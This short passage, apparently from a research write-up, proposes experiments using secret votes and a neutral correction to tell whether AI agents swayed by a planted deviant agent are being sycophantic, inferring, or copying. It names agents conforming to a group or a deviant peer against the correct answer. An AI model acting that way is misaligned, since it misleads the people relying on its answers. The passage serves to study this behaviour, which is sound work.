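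Secret votes are a better way to tell which process is at work. Researchers could let a deviant agent influence a group, then make the next vote secret while keeping every message visible. A return to the original answers would point to sycophancy. If the agents kept the wrong answer, researchers could give them a credible correction that names neither answer. The wrong answer should then lose support if the agents were making inferences, but not if they were copying, because the correction doesn't change how often each answer appears.
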